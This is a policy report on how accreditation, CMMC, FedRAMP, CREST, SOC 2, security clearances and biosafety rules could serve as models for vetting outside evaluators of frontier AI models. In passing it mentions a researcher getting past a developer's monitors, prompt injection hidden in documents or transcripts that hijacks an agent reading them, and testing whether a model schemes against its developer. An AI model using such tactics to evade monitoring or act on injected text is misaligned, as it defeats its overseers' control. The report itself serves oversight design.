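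An auditor who meets the standard should be able to judge whether a developer has a procedure for assessing risk, has made someone responsible for it, and follows it. The standard does not require the auditor to have ever run a model, so an auditor might approve a developer's procedure for biological risk without knowing whether the developer's tests would reveal that risk.

The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Firms like Desai's can truthfully advertise their accreditation, and their experience is relevant to an audit of the companies' internal controls. A company that also wants to know what its model can do should ask exactly what the accreditation covers, and will usually need to hire someone else.

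### The three example organizations

The small nonprofit would probably do best in a proficiency test, because it is very good at elicitation and should recover more of a hidden ability than most larger rivals. The rest of the process would be harder. ISO/IEC 17025 sets no minimum size, and very small laboratories hold accreditation, but the nonprofit's six staff would have to write procedures, audit themselves and authorize one another for particular tasks while continuing to test models. They could first apply for accreditation in one kind of test to keep the scope narrow.

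During their visit, the assessors would need to watch a test, but the nonprofit's real work involves an unreleased model whose existence is secret. Letting them watch that work would reveal the secret to more people. The nonprofit could demonstrate its method on a public model instead, though the assessors would then learn less about how it handles sensitive transcripts. They would check that staff had signed confidentiality agreements and that the computer systems were protected from unauthorized access, as the standard requires, but they would not normally find out whether a determined hacker could steal the login.

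The audit firm would struggle to gain accreditation. It could write an excellent manual within weeks, but it would have no test results to show, and a proficiency test would quickly reveal its inexperience. It would have to hire or buy expertise to qualify. Its other business with developers would be less of an obstacle than one might expect, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify and deal with threats to its impartiality, and allows customers to pay for their tests. Even a developer's own testing team could apply for accreditation, so the certificate would be poor evidence of independence.

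The embedded specialist fits the standard least well. The standard makes a laboratory responsible for conditions even when it works at someone else's site, so the specialist would need the right to refuse a job, or to qualify its report, if the developer's set-up made good work impossible. Having that right in writing would be valuable. But much of the specialist's work can't be repeated. After METR's researcher found a way past Anthropic's monitors, Anthropic could fix the weaknesses, so a second person would have faced a different target. Work that depends this heavily on professional judgement is closer to inspection, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 17020, and to the attacks that cybersecurity firms carry out for clients.

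## Accreditation of firms that assess cybersecurity

Cybersecurity firms are the closest working comparison to AI evaluators. Clients give them access to systems that hold secrets, and the firms learn where those systems are weak. Governments and industry bodies have vetted these firms for well over a decade, and they usually examine an applicant's own defences more closely than laboratory accreditors do. This is useful for AI evaluation because developers mostly worry about an evaluator losing confidential information.

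### How the Pentagon vets its assessors

The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, many of which hold "controlled unclassified information". The government has to protect this material, which includes some technical drawings, even though it isn't secret. Since 2017 contractors that hold it have had to follow security requirements published by NIST, but for years the department mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation.

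The US defence department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check its contractors' cybersecurity. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the programme's three levels. At Level 1, companies assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and companies with defence-related information must have an outside firm assess them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and the government assesses companies itself.

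The outside firms have to qualify first. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) counts 12 requirements for them. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit that works for the department under a no-cost contract, checks ten:

- an application, two fees, an interview and proof of insurance;
- a background check on the organization;
- a review of foreign ownership, control or influence;
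- a signed agreement and code of professional conduct;
- an appeals process for companies that dispute an assessment;
- a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, on staff or under contract.

A government team also assesses the firm's own systems against the same 110 requirements that the firm will check in others. Assessors must pass a "Tier 3" background investigation before they can work on a Level 2 assessment, according to ISACA, the association that now certifies them. The government uses the same investigation for Secret clearances, but the assessors don't receive a clearance. Once authorized, a firm can start work and has a little over two years to gain full accreditation.

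The most useful idea here is the rule that assessors must meet the level they assess. An assessor collects evidence of its clients' weaknesses, so an intruder could learn how to attack all of them. An evaluator that works with several developers poses the same risk. METR's risk report, for example, drew on private information from four developers.

The government also sensibly examines a firm's security before the firm sees any client's systems, and lets full accreditation come later. An AI scheme could use the same order, since a tester can repeat a weak test but can't recover a leaked transcript.

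The scheme has not always worked as written. The inspector general reviewed 11 authorized firms and found that the Cyber AB had approved two without keeping their signed agreements and codes of conduct, and four without verifying that their quality control leads were certified. It had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had both required specialists on staff or under contract. Government assessors had generally done the work required of them, so the firms' computer security was in better order than the records on their staff. The inspector general blamed the department for having no process to check the Cyber AB's work. An AI scheme would need someone to check a sample of the accreditor's files, as the inspector general did.

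### The three organizations under these rules

Suppose a similar scheme covered AI evaluators, with credentials in model testing in place of the ones in CMMC.

The small nonprofit would have the hardest time. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) explains that a CMMC assessment requires an assessor, a lead assessor and a separate quality reviewer. A similar rule would require half of the nonprofit's six staff for every test. The foreign-ownership review would cover its funders and board, and the background investigations would cover each employee. Some staff are foreign nationals who may not be eligible for the ordinary investigation, though the CMMC rule lets the department accept an equivalent one.

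The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor firm and most of the rest would be the company's own time. This assumes that the company already has the required security. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, put the total at up to $594,000. The nonprofit could reduce the cost by building what BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* calls a secure enclave, a small separate system for the sensitive material. The nonprofit would keep the developer's login and the transcripts there, so the assessment wouldn't cover its ordinary office computers.

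The audit firm would pass fairly easily. BDO, a large accounting firm, already employs certified CMMC assessors. Passing would be good evidence that the firm could protect a developer's records, but weaker evidence that it could test a model. The rules let a firm hire its certified specialists under contract, so one contractor might qualify a firm with no other experience of AI. The inspector general's findings suggest that an accreditor might not check whether that contractor still worked for the firm.

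The background investigations and the code of conduct would help more with the embedded specialist than the assessment of the company's own systems would. An accreditor can withdraw an individual's credential, so a researcher who talked about a client's weaknesses would risk losing the right to do this work for anyone. That risk deters someone who wants a long career in the field, but it does little to stop an honest researcher from carelessly saying too much.

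### The shortage of assessors

There were 92 authorized assessor firms in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) puts the number at 103 by early May 2026. According to CSIS, there were 633 certified individual assessors in late 2025. By the end of June 2026, there were 1,013.

In spring 2026, the consultancy Ancitus quoted a Pentagon estimate that more than 76,000 contractors need Level 2 certification. The head of ISACA's credentialing programme expected over 100,000 to need it, according to SC Media. By the end of June 2026, only 1,717 had been certified.

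The waiting times are less certain. Ancitus estimated them at six months and growing in spring 2026. In May, Redspin, one of the first authorized assessor firms, told ExecutiveGov that its next slot was around November, also about six months away. But its security chief disputed that waits were long, since earlier slots often opened up. Most of these figures come from companies that sell CMMC services and benefit when contractors hurry.

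In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, because a developer that finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments for many new contracts from 10 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, attributes the suspension to both prohibitive costs and the shortage of assessors, while CSIS considers the effect on small businesses the main reason. Contractors still have to meet the security requirements and assess themselves. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reported on 30 October that a task force had discussed options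 including restarting the phase in a narrower form, but that the department had approved none of them.

### How long would the queue have been?

Summit 7 disagrees that there was a shortage, arguing that assessors had free slots and that most contractors weren't ready to be assessed. It bases its estimate of capacity on teams of two assessors that each complete two assessments a month. A quality reviewer can handle four a month, so each team also needs half a reviewer, or 2.5 people in all. Dividing 1,013 assessors by 2.5 gives 405 teams. Summit 7 assumes that only half of them are working, which gives about 405 assessments a month. Contractors earned 279 certificates in June, so there was room for more.

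The same figures look much worse against total demand. Of the 76,000 companies in the Pentagon's count, 1,717 are certified, which leaves 74,283. Certificates last three years, so assessors can keep 36 times as many companies certified as they certify each month.

| Pace | Assessments a month | Time to assess the other 74,283 | Companies they could keep certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output in June 2026 | 279 | 22 years | 10,000 |
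| Summit 7's estimate, half the teams working | 405 | 15 years | 14,600 |
| All of Summit 7's teams working | 810 | 7.6 years | 29,200 |

Keeping all 76,000 certified would take about 2,100 assessments a month, more than seven times the output in June. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI, another company in the CMMC business, gives a much higher capacity of 1,496 assessments a month for February 2026, when contractors earned only 125 certificates, but even that is below the 2,100 needed. Summit 7 is probably right that the immediate problem in June was contractors who were not ready, but if they had all become ready, they would have faced a very long wait for assessment.

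### Would phasing have avoided it?

One reply is that the shortage of assessors arose because assessments became mandatory suddenly. Few firms train assessors before there is a market for them, and a deadline then brings all the customers at once. On this view, a scheme that started small and grew with its workforce would have avoided the shortage.

There is good evidence for the first half of this. TrustedSec's *CMMC is not cancelled* describes a rush of contractors seeking audits before the deadline, including some that should have met the requirements years earlier and others that wrongly believed they needed an audit. The workforce also grew in response to demand, by 60% between late 2025 and June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, capacity would reach 2,100 a month in around two years even by Summit 7's cautious estimate, shortly before the final phase was due to begin in November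 2028. Growth may slow, however, because the people who are easiest to recruit tend to join first.

The Defense Department phased CMMC in over three years, but large contractors demanded Level 2 from their suppliers before the schedule required it. They did so even when the suppliers' work didn't require sensitive information, in case it did later. Some Pentagon offices also asked for outside assessments early. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* spreads demand over seven years, with a peak of about 16,000 certifications a year in the fourth and fifth, and warns that bottlenecks are inevitable if contractors put off getting certified.

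So phasing by date is probably too weak on its own. An AI scheme could begin each stage only once enough evaluators were accredited, and stop developers and agencies from demanding accreditation any earlier. It would have far fewer organizations to assess than CMMC, so the queue for accreditation itself would be manageable. The danger would come if a law required an accredited evaluator to test each model before release, and took effect when only two or three evaluators had been accredited.

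### FedRAMP and the standard for inspectors

A scheme can also reduce the work in each assessment. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US government agencies, has been trying to do this. Traditionally, a cloud company hires a firm to assess its security, and the government uses the firm's report to decide whether agencies may use the service.

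The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits firms that assess cybersecurity under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, with extra requirements for FedRAMP work. CMMC assessors eventually need accreditation under the same standard. An inspector examines something and judges whether it meets a set of requirements. This takes professional judgement, so the standard focuses on the inspectors. The firm must define what they need to know, supervise them, and watch them at work.

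The standard's 2012 edition also sorts inspection bodies into three types by independence:

- Type A is independent of everyone with a stake in what it inspects.
- Type B is a separate unit that inspects only for its own parent organization.
- Type C inspects for outside customers but belongs to an organization that may also design or supply the same kind of thing, with safeguards to keep the two jobs apart.

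A developer's internal testing team would resemble Type B, and a company that sells AI safeguards and also tests them would resemble Type C. Printing the type on each report would be an easy way to tell readers how independent the evaluator is of the developer.

ISO/IEC 17020 suits the work of embedded specialists, which often can't be repeated, but it would be a poor substitute for proficiency testing for evaluations that measure a model's capabilities.

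The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the old process, a company wrote a security plan that often ran to hundreds of pages, found an agency to sponsor it, and might wait more than a year. Under the new one, it shows that it meets "key security indicators", as far as possible through repeated automated checks with machine-readable results. The first pilots didn't require an agency sponsor. Assessors still take part, but they spend less time on written descriptions and more on whether the automated checks measure what the company claims.

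SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, similarly wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

Automated checks would suit AI evaluators well. A developer could see every day whether an evaluator's logins came from approved devices, whether people who had left still had access, and whether a supposedly isolated test machine could reach the internet. An automatic alert on spending could have caught the theft of METR's key within days, whereas an assessment every three years would very likely have missed it. The checks would have to report on the evaluator's security without revealing its prompts or results to the developer. They would miss anything that people do away from a computer.

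### CREST's accreditation for testing AI

CREST is an international nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, particularly those that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. A government contract may require CREST accreditation, but many firms seek it because customers ask for it. According to DNV's *We are CREST accredited*, an applicant undergoes an audit of its operating procedures, testing approaches and security measures.

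In August 2026 CREST opened an accreditation, Security Testing of AI, for firms that test the security of clients' systems built on generative AI and large language models. Tarre (2026) explains in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that buyers had no recognized way to judge whether a tester had the necessary expertise. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, so CREST also examines their ordinary security practices.

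Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* lists what CREST assesses: technical expertise, testing methods, governance and quality controls, tools, how a firm evaluates AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Testers have to consider the whole system around the model, including its data sources, memory, plugins and other software that acts on its output. This scope is sensible because an attacker may find it easier to hide instructions in a document the model will read (prompt injection) than to attack the model directly.

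The accreditation is easy to confuse with another that CREST opened in July, for firms that use AI in their own penetration tests. Such a firm could be good at using AI to attack an ordinary website without knowing how to attack an AI system. By 28 July, more than 50 members had started the process for this second accreditation, according to Simpson (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the first ten have since received it. The quick start suggests that adding a module to an existing accreditation is much faster than building a scheme from nothing. By comparison, CMMC began as a new scheme in 2020 and had 103 authorized firms six years later.

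The AI testing accreditation covers a fairly small part of what frontier evaluators do. It concerns whether someone could subvert a product that contains a model. Testing whether the model could help a user make a pathogen, or would scheme against its developer, takes different skills. The areas CREST assesses also don't specifically include containing a dangerous agent during a test, which is what Irregular got wrong. The accreditation would be a reasonable starting point for the embedded specialist, whose work includes attacking a developer's monitoring. The nonprofit would first have to qualify as a penetration testing firm, which makes little sense if it only measures biological risks.

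### What a SOC 2 report can show

Most evaluators are more likely to have a SOC 2 report than any of these accreditations. The report follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the auditor's opinion covers up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the organization chooses the other subjects and which of its systems to include. A developer should therefore check that an evaluator's report covers confidentiality and includes the systems that will hold the developer's material.

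Suppose an evaluator promises to close a researcher's accounts within a day of the researcher leaving. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the evaluator had a suitable procedure in place on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor takes the list of people who left over, say, six months and checks when their accounts were closed. The report lists any failures as exceptions, even when the overall opinion is favourable, so this list is often the most informative part.

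A Type II report is clearly better evidence, but it has limits. If nobody left the six-person nonprofit during those six months, the auditor had no departures to test. At larger organizations, the auditor usually checks only a sample and can miss failures. If an evaluator mishandled 2% of its access keys and the auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled key would be about 40% (1 − 0.98^25). Neither type of report requires the auditor to try to break in, so a developer that wants to know whether a determined attacker could steal its login should also ask for a recent penetration test.

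The criteria are likely to change soon. KPMG expects the AICPA's coming revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

In 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering of SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, says that AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new capabilities and incidents. Certification involves testing a particular product. When KPMG (2026) obtained certification for one of its own agents, the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection.

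This combination would not show that an evaluator can test a frontier model, because AIUC-1 covers an AI product and SOC 2 covers an organization's controls. It could help show whether an evaluator's own AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Evaluators increasingly use such agents to read long transcripts, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A transcript from a misbehaving model might contain text that hijacks the agent reading it, and that agent may have access to everything else the evaluator holds. Repeated prompt-injection tests might find this vulnerability, which an ordinary SOC 2 examination would probably not look for.

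## Security clearances for companies and their sites

Clearances cover only classified information, and most frontier models are not classified, so clearances have limited use in AI testing. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification in the United States, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A model that a company trained with its own money normally meets none of these conditions, so the developer can let people without clearances test it.

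METR could not get a clearance just to test Claude, because the government clears only companies that need classified information for government work. Clearing evaluators for such testing would therefore require either a new law that extends the system to private models or a separate scheme that copies it.

### Finding a sponsor

The American rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, covering at least 90% of the government's classified contracts. A company cleared under these rules holds a "facility clearance", which, despite its name, belongs to the company and not to a building.

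A company can't apply for its own clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. It can be sponsored while still bidding for a contract.

Sponsors are hard to find. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) draws on interviews and questionnaires from 105 organizations, mostly defence contractors and firms that provide them with security services. Some said that contracting officials were too busy to sponsor newcomers or didn't know how. Large contractors can sponsor smaller ones, but they have an incentive to choose subcontractors that already hold a clearance. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, deliberately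 sought the industry's view, so its account probably makes the system look somewhat worse than it is.

An evaluator of private models would have no classified contract and no obvious sponsor for a clearance. A developer with a clearance for its own government work could hire the evaluator as a subcontractor on a classified job, but the evaluator would then have obtained its clearance through a company it is supposed to examine.

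### What the government checks

The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. Its most senior manager, its security officer, and the official responsible for detecting insider threats need personal clearances, though one person may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA can also require clearances for other people with influence over the company, such as a board member with a veto, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

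According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, a company has 20 days after DCSA accepts its sponsorship to send its ownership charts and other documents. By day 45 it must submit fingerprints and requests to investigate its key managers. Jones reports that DCSA returns 67% of packages because something is missing or incomplete.

The company must also declare any foreign ownership, control or influence on a form, the SF-328, which covers matters such as foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. MITRE's respondents took 138 hours on average to complete the newest version, with a range from 3 to 300. The form asks for sensitive business information that companies don't usually share, and respondents found getting it from venture capital firms particularly difficult.

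Foreign ties don't automatically disqualify a company. DCSA can negotiate measures to limit a foreign owner's influence, such as putting government-approved US citizens on the board as outside directors. The company may also have to control its electronic communications with its owner. For some especially sensitive categories, including nuclear weapons data, the agency that controls the information must also agree before certain foreign-owned companies can see it, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system from the National Archives.

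A similar declaration from AI evaluators would be useful, even without the rest of the process. A developer could make a more informed decision about access if it knew who funds an evaluator, who sits on its board and who else pays it. The declaration would also reveal financial ties to competing developers, which may matter more than a small foreign donation.

### Storage, reporting and inspections

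A company's clearance lets its cleared staff see classified information, but the company needs separate approval of its safeguards, such as safes and alarms, before it can store any. Each computer system that handles classified information also needs its own authorization. A company can avoid most of these requirements by sending its staff to work at a government site.

Cleared companies have a continuing duty to tell the government about lost or compromised information, suspicious contacts, worrying information about cleared employees, and changes in ownership or management. They have 30 days to report significant changes in their foreign ties. At a meeting recorded by the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), an industry representative asked DCSA to extend this deadline.

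The duty to report suspicious contacts is one of the best parts to copy. METR learned from a warning that hackers were targeting it. If evaluators had to report such approaches to a shared contact point, a group that tried several evaluators in turn would be easier to notice.

DCSA generally aims to review each company's site every 12 or 18 months. GAO counted just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025 for more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about one review per facility every 2.7 years. According to Jones, officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed.

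If a review goes badly, DCSA can invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from taking new classified work but may let it continue existing contracts. DCSA can also revoke the clearance. Jones counts 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal 2025. A penalty like invalidation would suit AI evaluators well, since a developer could pause new access without abandoning a nearly finished test.

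### How long clearance takes

DCSA does not publish an average time for clearing a company, and the best available figures cover only parts of the process. The figures for individuals come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that reported DCSA's latest numbers for contractors' employees in 2026.

| Part of the process | Time |
|---|---|
| Foreign-ownership review, from submitting the form to final approval | 40 weeks on average |
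| Full clearance of a new company with foreign ties | Up to three years |
| Secret clearance for an individual | 197 days on average |
| Top Secret clearance for an individual | 243 days on average |

The company figures come from MITRE's respondents, who may remember bad experiences more readily than smooth ones. The individual figures include all cases, while the government used to report only the fastest 90%, so comparing them with older numbers would exaggerate any slowdown. GAO (2025) found that more than 60% of the fiscal 2024 clearance data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

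A company with no foreign ties would get its clearance in roughly seven to nine months if DCSA accepted its documents the first time. This estimate assumes that the company submits its managers' investigation requests on day 45. A Secret clearance then takes another 176 days and a Top Secret clearance another 223, leaving out the first three weeks of the individual process, which would overlap with the company's preparations. DCSA can grant an interim clearance sooner, at its sole discretion.

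The wait may get longer, because DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June (Performance Accountability Council, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026). An evaluator that applied for clearance when a developer offered it access would probably still be waiting when the model came out.

### The British equivalent

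British companies that keep material classified SECRET or above on their own premises need a Facility Security Clearance, formerly known as List X status. They too need a sponsor with a contract that requires the clearance. The government examines their ownership, management and site, while a separate agency, United Kingdom Security Vetting, checks individuals.

The British system is somewhat less restrictive for foreign staff. Applicants for a Security Check, the usual level for regular access to SECRET material, normally need to have lived in the UK for five years but don't always need British nationality. Individual posts can have stricter rules. A research group with staff from several countries might therefore be able to clear more of them in the UK than in the US.

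### Where model testing is already classified

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whether or not the government produced it. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, many of which are secret. The model's output might also be Restricted Data.

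This work therefore requires government involvement. In 2024, Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, test Claude in a Top Secret environment. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The government had given Anthropic's staff a list of warning signs at a classification level they could work with. A private evaluator without clearances could test such a filter with ordinary questions, but it couldn't reliably grade the model's answers when the filter failed.

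Classified tests also create a security problem. A tester can't enter a classified question into a model on the developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to run the model on a system approved for classified information. That can mean storing another copy of the weights there. The government may guard that copy well, but the developer has to trust the government's security as well as its own.

The federal tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 are classified too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, including those run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These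 centres already have secure sites, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

Using the centres is a sensible way to get a second opinion on classified tests without waiting for new clearances. They have done AI and cybersecurity projects for the government, but that is different from experience in getting frontier models to show their full abilities. They also depend on the Defense Department, so they can criticize a developer more freely than they can criticize the government.

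### The argument for clearing evaluators

The argument for going further, and clearing people who test unclassified models, has three premises:

1. Foreign states will try to steal frontier models or the secrets behind them.
2. Evaluators are an easier way in than developers.
3. Clearance makes evaluators much harder to exploit.

The first premise is very plausible. GAO reports that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from American companies thousands of times a year. A model that can find unknown software flaws would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Hurel and colleagues also treat exploitation by state-sponsored actors during outside testing as a material risk. No foreign state has been publicly linked to the incidents at evaluators described earlier. METR's intruders seemed to want money, and the people who gained access to Mythos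 were apparently enthusiasts. But competent spies would try to hide their involvement, so the lack of a known link is only weak evidence against the premise.

The second premise is wrong about weights that never leave the developer, but plausible for an evaluator's logins to models without safeguards and for what its embedded researchers know about the developer's defences.

Leading developers employ thousands of people, most of whom don't need a clearance for their work. If only outsiders had to be cleared, a foreign intelligence service could instead recruit one of the developer's own engineers. Clearing a nonprofit's six employees would reduce the risk only slightly unless the developer also vetted its own staff with similar access.

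### What insider cases say about the third premise

Several of the best-known American leaks came from people with clearances. Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013. Harold Martin, who had worked for the same company, Booz Allen Hamilton, took classified material home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Reality Winner, another contractor, mailed a classified report to journalists in 2017.

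The case of Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, is the closest to the Mythos incident. He shared classified documents with friends in a private online chat group, and the documents became public in 2023. His superiors had already caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no reason to read and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The failure to act on this warning sign probably mattered more than his background investigation.

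These cases prove that clearance doesn't stop every insider. They can't show how much it helps, because only people with access to secrets can leak them, and nearly all of those people are cleared. Millions of Americans hold clearances and major leaks are rare, but cleared workers also face monitoring and the threat of prison, so the background investigation may explain only part of that record. Nobody has made a fair test, which would compare cleared and uncleared people doing similar work under similar penalties.

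GAO counted 815 security violations at cleared companies in fiscal 2025, about one for every 15 cleared facilities. A violation is a failure that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. The count includes "data spills", in which someone puts classified information on an unclassified system. A background check would not prevent that kind of mistake, and would not have prevented the theft of METR's key or the open internet connection at Irregular.

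Investigators look for debts, undisclosed foreign contacts, criminal records and similar problems, which helps most against bribery and blackmail and less against people who want to impress friends or believe that a leak is right. The third premise is therefore partly true, and it is strongest for the few researchers whose knowledge a foreign state would pay for. The overall argument supports careful vetting of embedded evaluators, but gives little reason to require clearances for everyone who tests a model through an interface.

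### What clearance would cost

The biggest drawback of requiring clearances would probably be the loss of foreign researchers. Only US citizens, and not permanent residents, can get a full American clearance. Non-citizens can in rare cases get a limited access authorization, but it doesn't cover Top Secret information or nuclear weapons data. A British or French testing organization could not get an American company clearance, and would have to rely on its own government and on its country's agreements with the United States.

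AI research depends heavily on people who work outside the country where they were born, and few people are good at elicitation. If a rule removed the two best researchers from a team of six, the remaining four might be less likely to leak anything but more likely to miss a dangerous ability. For most tests run through an interface, the lower risk of a leak would not justify the higher risk of missing such an ability.

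Clearance also restricts publishing. Under the NISPOM, a contractor needs the government's approval before it publishes even unclassified information about a classified contract. People with access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence from its report in October 2026, but an evaluator working under a classified contract might not be allowed to say that anything was missing.

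The evaluator would also depend on its government sponsor for its clearance. DCSA can end a clearance when the company no longer needs classified information, so an evaluator that loses its contract can lose its clearance too. A government shutdown can also delay applications. On 31 October 2025, a month into a shutdown, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) announced that the agency would begin processing clearances for companies that supported "excepted activities", the work that continues during a shutdown. Tests of a private company's model would probably not have counted as excepted.

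A government could also use clearances to exclude its critics. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also ordered that clearances be suspended for people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An evaluator that embarrassed the government, or embarrassed a developer the government favoured, could reasonably fear similar treatment. Courts offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally defer to the government's decision.

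The regulation forbids companies to use a clearance for advertising or promotion. That rule makes sense for defence contractors, since advertising a clearance would tell spies whom to target. But it would also stop an evaluator from using its clearance as a mark of quality, and providing such a mark is one of the main purposes of accreditation.

### Three cheaper versions

One alternative is to vet individuals without clearing the company. The Pentagon already does this with the people who assess its contractors' cybersecurity. They pass a background investigation but do not receive a clearance. The company would not need a classified contract or approved safes. A researcher could also finish at one developer and start at another without a second investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone who already has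 suitable vetting.

Such checks also need not delay the start of work by months. About 80% of federal workers who undergo vetting can start on a preliminary decision, based on quick checks, while the full investigation continues. That figure is approximate because only about half of agencies supplied data. A developer could similarly let a researcher begin with less sensitive work. But Congress or an agency would first have to authorize government investigations for private testing. Vetting people also would not protect the evaluator's logins.

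An evaluator could also seek clearances for only a few of its staff, which suits tests that are already classified. The regulation allows a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if an agency explains the need and accepts the risk. Two cleared researchers could then grade a model's answers on nuclear weapons while their colleagues did the rest of the work. The company's senior manager would still need a clearance, and the uncleared staff could not check the classified work. This arrangement works best if the cleared researchers can share an unclassified conclusion that the rest of the team can use.

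The third alternative is a private scheme modelled on security clearance. Developers could agree on one body to check an evaluator's ownership and funding, confirm the identity and work history of named staff, and search criminal records where the law allows. Evaluators would report suspicious approaches and changes in funding. Several developers could rely on the same check, so a small organization would not have to answer the same questions for each one.

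A private body can't search intelligence files, so it would probably miss a well-prepared spy. It would also have to be careful about nationality, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship or national origin unless another law requires it. If results were shared, one wrong refusal could shut a researcher out of the whole field. The scheme would therefore need to give reasons and allow appeals, which would also help protect critics from developers that want to keep them out. For evaluators that work through a login, this scheme is the most practical of the three options.

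### The three organizations

The small nonprofit would fail at the first step because it has no sponsor. If an agency did give it a classified contract, its director would have to be a US citizen and pass an investigation. At MITRE's average of 138 hours, the foreign-ownership form alone would take one employee about three and a half weeks. Most of the foreign staff would then lose access to the classified part of the work, making the nonprofit worse at what it does best. A private check on all six and live monitoring of their login would address the real risk at a much lower cost.

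The audit firm would have the easiest time getting cleared, since large consulting and accounting firms often do government work and many have separate units with cleared staff. A clearance would not show whether the firm could test a model. DCSA would need to look carefully at the firm's foreign affiliates and other clients, since GAO reported in 2024 on the national security risks of contractors that consult for both the American and Chinese governments.

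Clearance fits embedded specialists best, at least clearance of the individuals themselves. They know things a foreign state might pay for, and a background investigation could find debts or foreign ties that make someone vulnerable. The developer should still limit what each specialist can see. A private developer's defences are not classified, so a cleared researcher who described them to a competitor might breach a contract or steal a trade secret, but would not break the rules on classified information.

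## Biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Biosafety rules start with the pathogen a laboratory handles and get stricter as the pathogen gets more dangerous, whereas accreditors and clearance authorities start by examining the organization. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the four American biosafety levels. In the United States, these levels are guidance rather than government licences, and no single licence exists for high-containment laboratories, meaning those at the top two levels.

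### The four levels

Biosafety levels come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the manual as "not a regulatory requirement", although American laboratories often base their own policies on it.

| Level | Suitable for | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
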